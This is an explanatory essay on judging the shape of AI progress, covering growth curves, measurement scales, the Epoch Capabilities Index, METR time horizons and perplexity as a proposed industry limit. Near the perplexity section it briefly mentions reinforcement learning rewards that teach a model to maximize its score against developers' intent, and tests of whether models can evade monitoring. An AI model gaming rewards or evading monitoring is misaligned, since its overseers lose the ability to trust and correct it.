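# Smooth, Exponential, Accelerating or Slowing: Judging the Shape of AI Progress

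## What smooth, exponential, accelerating and decelerating progress mean

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by scoring each new system on some measure of capability and plotting the scores against release dates. The trend has a level, a slope and a shape, where the shape is how the slope changes over time. Much of the disagreement about where AI will be in a few years is about shape. Suppose a measure started at 1 and reached 2 after a year. Someone who expects it to rise by 1 every year will predict a level of 5 after four years, while someone who expects it to double every year will predict 16. Neither person expects an abrupt change.

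Formulas clear up most of the confusion about these terms. In everyday use, people say "exponential" when they mean "fast", use "accelerating" in two ways that often conflict, and take "smooth" to mean "slow".

### Smoothness

Progress is smooth when it has no large sudden jumps, so each period's gain is close to what the recent trend suggests. The opposite is a discontinuity, which occurs when one advance pushes a measure well above the level expected from past progress, as defined in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work). The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

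The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the trend it is compared with. If a product lifts some measure from 4 to 32 overnight, the jump equals three years of progress if the measure had been doubling every year, but 28 years if it had been gaining one unit a year. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to judgment. Extrapolation can also fail without a single large jump. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of the industrial revolution. Technology advanced much faster in the 1800s than in the 1700s, so extrapolating from the 1700s would have failed, even though no single invention caused the whole change. The same post notes that a function can be mathematically continuous and still climb very steeply.

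A jump is a level shift if the old slope resumes afterwards from a higher starting point. A break is a date when the slope changes abruptly, with or without a jump.

### The shapes and their formulas

One equation covers most of the shapes. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it over from growth economics:

dA/dt = k·A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a positive constant, and the exponent r sets the shape of the curve. Each time the level doubles, the speed changes by a factor of 2^r. With r = 0 the speed never changes, which is linear growth. With r = 1 the speed doubles whenever the level doubles, which is exponential growth. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential (r = ½ gives a quadratic curve), and a negative r gives growth that slows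 as the level rises. Any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a term to the exponential equation, giving dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the extra term is negligible and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K (the inflection point). Near the ceiling, the two terms nearly cancel and growth almost stops.

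| Shape | Formula | On an ordinary chart | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A = a + b·log(1 + t) | Rises ever more gently | Flattens even sooner |
| Linear | A = A₀ + b·t | Straight line | Bends towards flat |
| Logistic | A = K / (1 + c·e^(−kt)) | S-shape under a ceiling | Nearly straight, then bends flat |
| Exponential | A = A₀·e^(kt) | Curves upward | Straight line |
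| Hyperbolic | A = C / (T − t)^a | Curves up to a vertical wall at date T | Curves up to the same wall |

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal multiplications, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. The slope of a line on the chart at any point is the proportional growth rate. The chart is therefore well suited to checking whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth appears as a straight line and any departure from it appears as a bend.

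Doubling time gives an equivalent test. It stays constant in exponential growth, keeps lengthening in subexponential growth (as with the logarithmic, linear and logistic curves), and keeps shrinking in superexponential growth. World output grew superexponentially, with pauses, for most of two millennia, and has since grown subexponentially. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long it took to double, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last of these ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still.

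Superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if its doubling times shrink fast enough. If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes four fifths as long as the one before, the times are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to five years. If the times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum has no upper limit, so growth stays finite at every date. Ord's example of superexponential growth that stays finite is dA/dt = A·log A, which produces a double exponential, A₀^(e^t). Ord also defines "superexponential" more strictly, requiring a curve that eventually overtakes every exponential. A doubling time that fell from seven months to four and then stayed at four would not meet that definition, though growth would be superexponential in the looser sense while the doubling time was falling.

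Few people expect hyperbolic growth to actually reach infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, observes that friction in finite systems usually slows growth well before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola can still be a good model for a while. It climbs so steeply that even a short period of good fit might cover an enormous range of capability.

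### Five series with the same first year

In the table below every series starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year.

| Series | Formula (t in years) | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂(1 + t) | 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10 / (1 + 9·(4/9)^t) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
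| Doubling time shrinking by a fifth each doubling | (1 − t/5)^(−3.106) | 1 | 2 | 4.9 | 17 | 148 |

All five series are smooth, in that none contains a jump and anyone who knew the right formula could predict every value. The two measurements from the first year are the same in every series, yet by year 4 the highest is about 45 times the lowest. An extra measurement at six months would not help much, because the linear series would be at 1.50, the logistic at 1.43, the exponential at 1.41 and the superexponential at 1.39. Telling the last three apart would require a measure accurate to about one percent, and no measure of AI capability is that accurate.

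Over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is close to its tangent, the straight line that touches it at one point. This is because the gap between curve and tangent shrinks roughly with the square of the time covered, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to the time. For the exponential series, the tangent misses about 3 percent of the gain over one month and 31 percent over a full year. The same holds on a logarithmic chart, where it is more misleading. A short run of points along a straight line there looks like proof of exponential growth, but a logistic or mildly superexponential curve would have produced nearly the same picture.

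A ceiling is especially hard to detect when progress is still far below it. If the logistic ceiling in the table is raised from 10 to 100 and the first year stays the same, the later values become 3.96, 7.7 and 14.4. An exponential with no ceiling gives 4, 8 and 16, so the two curves differ by one percent after two years.

### Two meanings of "accelerating"

In physics, an object accelerates when its speed rises. By the same definition, a capability trend accelerates when its yearly gain keeps growing, as all exponential growth does. The exponential series in the table gains 1, 2, 4 and 8 in its four years. But its proportional growth rate is 100 percent every year, so someone who thinks in percentages would be equally correct to call it steady. For that person, "accelerating" means that the growth rate is rising, which happens only in superexponential growth. In the series with the shrinking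 doubling time, the growth rate rises from 100 percent to about 144, 252 and 761 percent.

The two usages conflict in the logistic series. Its yearly gains are 1, 1.6, 2.0 and 1.8, so for most of the period it is speeding up in the physicist's sense. But its growth rate falls throughout, from 100 percent to 80, 55 and 32. A newspaper that reported accelerating progress in year 3 would be right, and so would an economist who replied that progress was slowing.

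In older writing on AI, "accelerating change", a label associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, refers to smooth exponential curves, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. On such curves the gains rise while the growth rate stays constant, so "accelerating" can mean either that the gains are rising or that the growth rate is. "Decelerating" can likewise mean that either one is falling. Both words are clear only when the writer names the scale and says whether the gain or the growth rate is changing.

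### Smooth does not mean slow

In AI forecasting, the distinction between smooth and slow progress goes back mainly to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People had usually pictured a slow takeoff as one that took decades. Christiano instead defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two.

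Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by any ordinary standard. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires 9 percent annual growth, doubling in four years requires 19 percent, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. In a slow takeoff, growth passes through all of these rates as it rises, so it is continuous and superexponential. The definition rules out only a direct jump from ordinary to explosive growth.

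The argument for expecting this path has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somewhat worse AI will come first. The second is that this AI would already affect the world nearly as much as the better AI that follows. If both are right, the large effects begin before the most powerful systems exist.

A commenter on the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, AI output triples every year, and human output stays at 1. As AI output goes from 1/9 to 1/3 to 1 to 3, total output goes from 1.11 to 1.33 to 2 to 4, growing by 20, 50 and then 100 percent. Total output also roughly doubles over the four years before that final doubling, and more than doubles if human output grows at all, so Christiano's condition holds. AI output grows at a constant rate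 throughout, but the economy goes from being barely affected by AI to doubling in a year because AI output overtakes human output.

Continuous progress can still be very fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is a terrible place to ski even though it is continuous, with no point much higher than its neighbours a millimetre away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff could be sudden, disputed that smooth progress in technology implies smooth effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that a technology nearly always has a precursor but denies that this settles much. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained few new ideas, but it still broke the trend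 in Go performance. I think the lesson for reading charts holds whichever side is right about takeoff.

Whichever side is right about takeoff, progress that is smooth on one measure may not be smooth on another, so a smooth benchmark trend does not guarantee a smooth effect on jobs or security.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

One of the two data series that dominate the debate about the shape of AI progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The task length at which that chance is 50 percent is the system's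 time horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 works on them, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. On a logarithmic chart of time horizons, a straight line means a constant doubling time. METR reads its data that way, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the same data. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

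The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 159 to 166. On a chart with an ordinary axis, Epoch AI fits straight lines to the models that had the highest score when they came out. In data up to September 2026, the line for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) rises 14 points a year, and the line for the earlier kind rises 6. Each line shows linear growth, and the change from the shallower to the steeper line is a break. ECI points have no natural zero, so only the yearly gain in points is meaningful, not the percentage growth or doubling time of a score. The same models can therefore follow a straight line on Epoch AI's axis and an exponential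 in METR's hours.

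## How the scale of measurement changes the shape of a trend

Epoch AI's straight line and METR's exponential can both be right, because the shape of a trend depends on the units of the vertical axis, and AI capability has no agreed units. Only some claims about a trend hold regardless of the units chosen.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale records only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the first runner beat the second, but not whether the gap was a tenth of a second or ten minutes. The numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the same order without losing information.

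On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50). "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, such as time in seconds, length in metres or temperature in kelvins.

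Calling a trend "exponential" requires a ratio scale, because it is a claim about ratios. If a measure goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years, adding 100 to every value shifts the zero and gives 101, 102, 104, 108. The yearly growth rate now rises from about 1 percent to 2 percent to nearly 4 percent, so the exponential series has become superexponential, though the thing being measured hasn't changed. The yearly gains are still 1, 2 and 4. "Accelerating" therefore needs only an interval scale if it means that the gains are growing, but it needs a ratio scale if it means that the growth rate is rising, and neither claim is meaningful on an ordinal scale.

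A benchmark score counts correct answers on a ratio scale, since 60 percent is twice as many as 30 percent, but it is closer to ordinal as a measure of skill. Someone who gets six questions out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50 percent better.

### How steady gains in ability become an S-curve in scores

Item response theory goes beyond order by modelling how ability turns into a score. It comes from educational testing, where students often sit different papers and examiners still need to compare them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the version behind the ECI:

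expected score = σ(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. The expected score is the gap between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the discrimination and passed through the logistic function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e^a.

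A benchmark's discrimination, or slope, determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but slopes of 0.08 (WeirdML) and 0.21 (ARC-AGI). To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody observes C, D or a directly, so Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from a table of benchmark scores. The table is full of gaps because most models have not taken most benchmarks, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method and stresses that it assumes nothing about how capability changes over time. The straight lines on Epoch AI's chart therefore do not come from an assumption that progress is steady.

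The formula uses ability and difficulty only through the gap between them, C − D. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This makes the ECI an interval scale at best.

Suppose ability rises at a constant rate g, so that C = C₀ + g·t. The score is then 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C₀ + g·t − D))), a logistic curve in time with its inflection point where ability equals difficulty. The table below uses an invented model family that gains 10 points a year and two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

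| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 125 | 135 | 145 | 155 | 165 |
| Score on the easier benchmark (difficulty 145) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Score on the harder benchmark (difficulty 165) | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |

Ability rose by 10 points in the last year, as it did every year. Someone watching only the easier benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped, but the score on the harder one quadrupled.

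Real scores behave much like this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4. GPT-4o reached 88.7 in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent legitimately, and scores were bound to flatten however the models' ability was changing.

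The post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* rightly objects to fitting exponential curves to benchmark scores, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. One such curve, on a benchmark called GDPval, doubled every 237 days and was only weeks from passing that limit. The post also argues that the S-shaped scores, taken at face value, are evidence that AI improvement is slowing. This does not follow, because ability that grows steadily or accelerates mildly would produce the same S shape.

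### Converting index points into hours

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) writes METR's model for the logarithm of an AI's odds of success on a task as α − β·log₂(t), where t is the time a human expert needs. The horizon h is the task length at which the AI has a 50% chance of success, so the log-odds equal β·(log₂ h − log₂ t). This is item response theory again, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Each additional unit of ability doubles the horizon, so steady gains in ability make the horizon grow exponentially when it is measured in hours.

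The conversion between the two measures needs only division. Suppose the ECI rises 14 points a year while time horizons double every four months. There are three doublings in a year, so one doubling corresponds to 14/3, or about 4.7 points. In symbols, with E for the ECI score:

h = h₀ · 2^((E − E₀) / 4.7)

GPT-5 had a score of 150 and a horizon of about 2.3 hours. At those rates, the best model would have a score of 164 and a horizon of about 18 hours a year later, and a score of 178 and a horizon of about 146 hours a year after that. The index gains 14 points each year, while the horizon gains 16 hours in the first year and 128 in the second. On METR's logarithmic axis, the two horizon gains have the same height.

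The 4.7 depends on both assumed rates. If horizons doubled only every six months, one doubling would correspond to 7 points. Direct comparisons support a figure near 4.7. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts a doubling at roughly 5 points when the index launched, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about 5 points for each doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success.

Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. If so, the ECI is an interval scale, and a straight line on it means steady progress. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that, in exchange for its generality, the index lacks a human baseline and a score that corresponds to artificial general intelligence. METR's hours, by contrast, have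 a concrete meaning but cover a narrower range of work.

Converting an index score into hours can also make it seem more meaningful than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares converted horizons with the length of tasks AI agents complete in daily work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the converted horizon was 33 times the task length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Part of the reason is that METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular code can be up to ten times faster. On a logarithmic chart, a constant error of this kind would shift the whole line without changing its slope, but the essay argues that the error has grown over time, which would change the slope too.

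### The argument that AI capability has no good vertical axis

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian list among the critics of METR's chart, argued in August 2026 that neither the straight line nor the exponential is the true shape of AI progress. He said the two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

Any such measurement requires two inferences, first from the test score to the trait that the test measures, and then from that trait to what people care about. For a sprinter both are easy, because being fast is nearly the same thing as recording fast times. For a footballer the second is harder. Sprint speed helps, but nobody thinks that a player who runs 10 percent faster is 10 percent better at football. Lewis thinks AI capability is much more like footballing ability than sprinting ability.

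The spacing of models on the ECI depends on its link function, the curve that connects ability to scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts rises from 27 to 50 percent, from 50 to 73 and from 73 to 88 as equal gains in ability. Psychometricians use the logistic curve by convention, but other curves can fit the scores just as well while spacing the models differently. The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models' abilities, and the scale is ordinal again.

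In practice, this makes little difference by itself. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. That similarity is worrying because rank is a very poor measure of progress, since it depends on how many models are released. Suppose one company has a far stronger unreleased model and every rival has given up. If the company releases the model in one go, the top rank rises by one. If it releases a hundred small upgrades that end with the same model on the same date, the top rank rises by a hundred, and the chart shows a burst of progress.

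Lewis sees a similar weakness in the ECI's benchmarks, although the index does not count releases. People write new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the abilities they measure. The index might therefore rise in a straight line even if ability were growing more slowly, while new benchmarks separated models over ever narrower ranges. The same could happen if growth were speeding up and new benchmarks covered wider ranges. Item response theory can distinguish these cases only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. The data are also thin, with about 50 benchmarks, about 200 models and many gaps.

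Lewis applies this to the apparent acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models arrived and many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. The benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the earlier ones. METR's task set changes in a similar way as the tasks get longer. The shortest are single steps from one collection, while most of the longer ones come from another that probably separates models more sharply. If so, both charts could show an acceleration because they began to include reasoning tests at about the time reasoning models appeared, and neither would independently confirm the other. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. It does explain why one long-running benchmark, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though a single benchmark is weak evidence.

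Lewis has a different objection to the exponential trend in time horizons. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for that person. An adult who has memorised the multiplication table answers much faster than a child who has to work it out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in maths could do far sooner. Studies of human test-takers fit this pattern, with completion times that roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The exponential may therefore come from how human completion times grow with difficulty, while AI improves at a steady rate. In METR's suite, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved.

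Treating the hours literally as amounts of capability also gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. The increase of 426 minutes is more than the 293 that came before it, so a single version update would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the example is a little unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon was very uncertain. When the horizon is measured at 80 percent success, the same update is only about 40 percent as large as everything before it, but even that is hard to believe as a statement about capability.

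Lewis accepts that the measures put models in roughly the right order, and that people can often tell a large gap from a small one. But the argument undermines any statement about the shape of "AI capability" that does not name a measure.

### Unequal tenfold jumps

Lewis's objection is partly philosophical, but part of it can be tested statistically. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

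They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve converts human time into difficulty for an AI. They required it never to fall, so longer tasks could not become easier on average, but otherwise fitted its shape to the data. If METR's assumption were exactly right, the curve would be a straight line.

The relationship between task length and difficulty for an AI was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and cover the same height on METR's chart. An AI whose ability rose steadily would seem to improve quickly through the flat stretch and then slow down.

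Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, lets related tasks resemble one another, and accounts for how repeated attempts by one AI at one task tend to end the same way. All the attempts agreed in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if they had been independent. To test their models, they split the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The flexible models did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a straight-line version that already improved on METR's own.

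Much of that improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the straight and flexible versions are nearly the same. The finding therefore affects conclusions about 2023 and 2024 more than conclusions about the latest models, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

Their model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these abilities happen to match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new model's own horizons do. METR's straight-line assumption still recovered ability well because the flat stretch is short and every task contributes to the estimate. This bears on Lewis's argument, since a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is then good evidence of steady gains in ability on these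 tasks, but weaker evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled at a steady rate.

METR's tasks run to about 30 hours. For longer tasks, the curve could flatten again or steepen, and a model that assumes a straight line would not show the change.

### Anchoring a scale to something outside it

One reply to Lewis is that a scale can be useful without measuring capability itself. Hardly anyone outside the field knows what an ECI score of 160 means. It is much easier to understand that an AI succeeds half the time on software tasks that take an expert four hours. Minutes also have a true zero, so evidence can support or refute the claim that time horizons are growing exponentially.

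Nguyen and Fithian call this step "capability anchoring". An analyst first estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI, then relates difficulty to an outside quantity such as human time, and reports the value of that quantity at which the AI has an even chance of success. Educators did something similar before METR with a reading scale called the Lexile Framework.

However, the outside quantity used as an anchor must predict which tasks an AI will fail, and equal steps in it should mean about the same thing everywhere on the scale. For METR's software tasks, human time meets the first condition well overall but fails the second between 2 and 30 minutes. In other domains, it can fail the first condition too. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time had little to do with AI success, and a later study that found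 the same weakness across a broad range of paid work.

Lewis prefers money and other economic measures because people already care about them. But these measures are only loosely linked to time horizons. Horizons rose from about one hour to five across 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers' speed ran from a 20 percent loss to a heavily qualified 20 percent gain. I think the defence of anchoring still succeeds on its own terms, because someone who needs to know when AI will complete week-long software projects can forecast that directly without defining "capability".

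### What survives a change of scale

Suppose one scale, z, is a smooth, strictly increasing function of another, y, so that z = g(y). The next table applies two such functions to the same exponential series.

| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Growing |
| log₂(y) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Constant |
| log₂(1 + log₂(y)) | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 | Shrinking |

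The rank order is the same in every row, and so is the date on which the series crosses any given threshold. For example, y reaches 8 in year 3, and the corresponding values, 3 and 2, also fall in year 3. Lead times are therefore the same too, so if one company's models reach each level eight months after another's, they do so on every scale. Forecasts of the form "AI will be able to do X by date Y" also don't depend on the scale, because they are about when a threshold is crossed.

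Gentle curvature does not survive. By the chain rule, the acceleration of z is

z″ = g′(y)·y″ + g″(y)·(y′)²

The first term carries over the acceleration of y. The second comes entirely from the bend in the conversion function, and it can outweigh the first in either direction. So if a curve fitted to time horizons bends slightly upward on a logarithmic chart, the bend might well vanish or reverse on another measure.

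An abrupt break in slope depends much less on the choice of scale, because no smooth conversion can create or remove one. The slope of z is g′(y) times the slope of y. The level y is the same just before and just after the break, so g′(y) is too. If the slope of y suddenly doubles, the slope of z therefore doubles on the same date.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 percent acceleration on the ECI in April 2024, but a 40 percent acceleration on METR's time horizons in October 2024. If a fixed number of ECI points always matched one doubling of the horizon, the two percentages would be the same. The mismatch may come from noise or from the different tasks behind the two measures, and it is a reason to treat the rule of 5 points per doubling as approximate. The scale itself can also add a kink to the trend if the conversion isn't smooth. Lewis explains the 2024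 acceleration this way, as the result of a seam between old and new tests.

### Prediction loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that doesn't use test questions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. To score the model, researchers take text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. The result is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

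In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a shared metric across companies. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", for use alongside other evaluations.

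Loss is an attractive scale because it has a mathematical definition and does not saturate when models master a particular set of questions. But its relation to ability is obscure, as Lewis would predict. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4, at 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

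Measuring proportional progress also requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which is some unknown number above 0 because text is partly unpredictable. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges this and expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models near that floor. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be a 16 percent cut in avoidable error if the floor were 0, but a 48 percent cut if it were 0.6. The same data can therefore support very different rates of proportional progress.

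Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures and found an abrupt break in February 2026. The rate at which loss was falling increased sevenfold, from about 0.022 to about 0.156 a year. A break that sharp would appear on any smooth rescaling of loss, but it could still be an artefact of the measurement, as Toby Ord worries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data, and that a change in how models divide text into tokens may have affected the earlier comparisons.

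A more basic limitation is that loss measures only pretraining. By Mowshowitz's reading, it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models still improved enormously over that time, mostly through later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this a central objection in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, can greatly raise ability without changing the underlying model's loss.

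Kaplan's evidence compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss are 22 points apart on the AECI. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet scores 12 points below o3. The two measures rank the models differently, and none of the changes of scale considered so far can fix that, because they all preserve order. A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

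Kaplan also expects developers to find ways around the number once it becomes a target. A cap on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score at the expense of what its developers wanted. Kaplan would rather combine benchmarks that test finished models, like the ECI, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors inside the companies.

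## Fitting curves to the length of tasks AI can complete

Researchers have fitted an exponential, an S-curve and several faster-than-exponential curves to METR's time horizons. All of them fit the measurements made up to late 2025 fairly closely. The curves that keep rising give dates up to about 10 months apart for when an AI will manage a month-long task, and years apart for much longer tasks. The S-curve implies that no AI will ever manage tasks of either length.

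### METR's two-stage method

METR starts with a set of tasks whose lengths it knows or has estimated. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less sensitive than an ordinary average to one very slow attempt. Each AI attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

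The first stage uses logistic regression to fit the success curve described earlier to each AI separately. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, the fitted values of the 50 percent horizon h and the slope β (how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer) are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The 80 percent horizon is then h·(1/4)^(1/β), when β is defined with natural logarithms. With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a tenth of the 50 percent one.

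The success curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, an improvement on very hard tasks can lower an AI's 80 percent horizon, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the metric's limits.

Many tasks are similar, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

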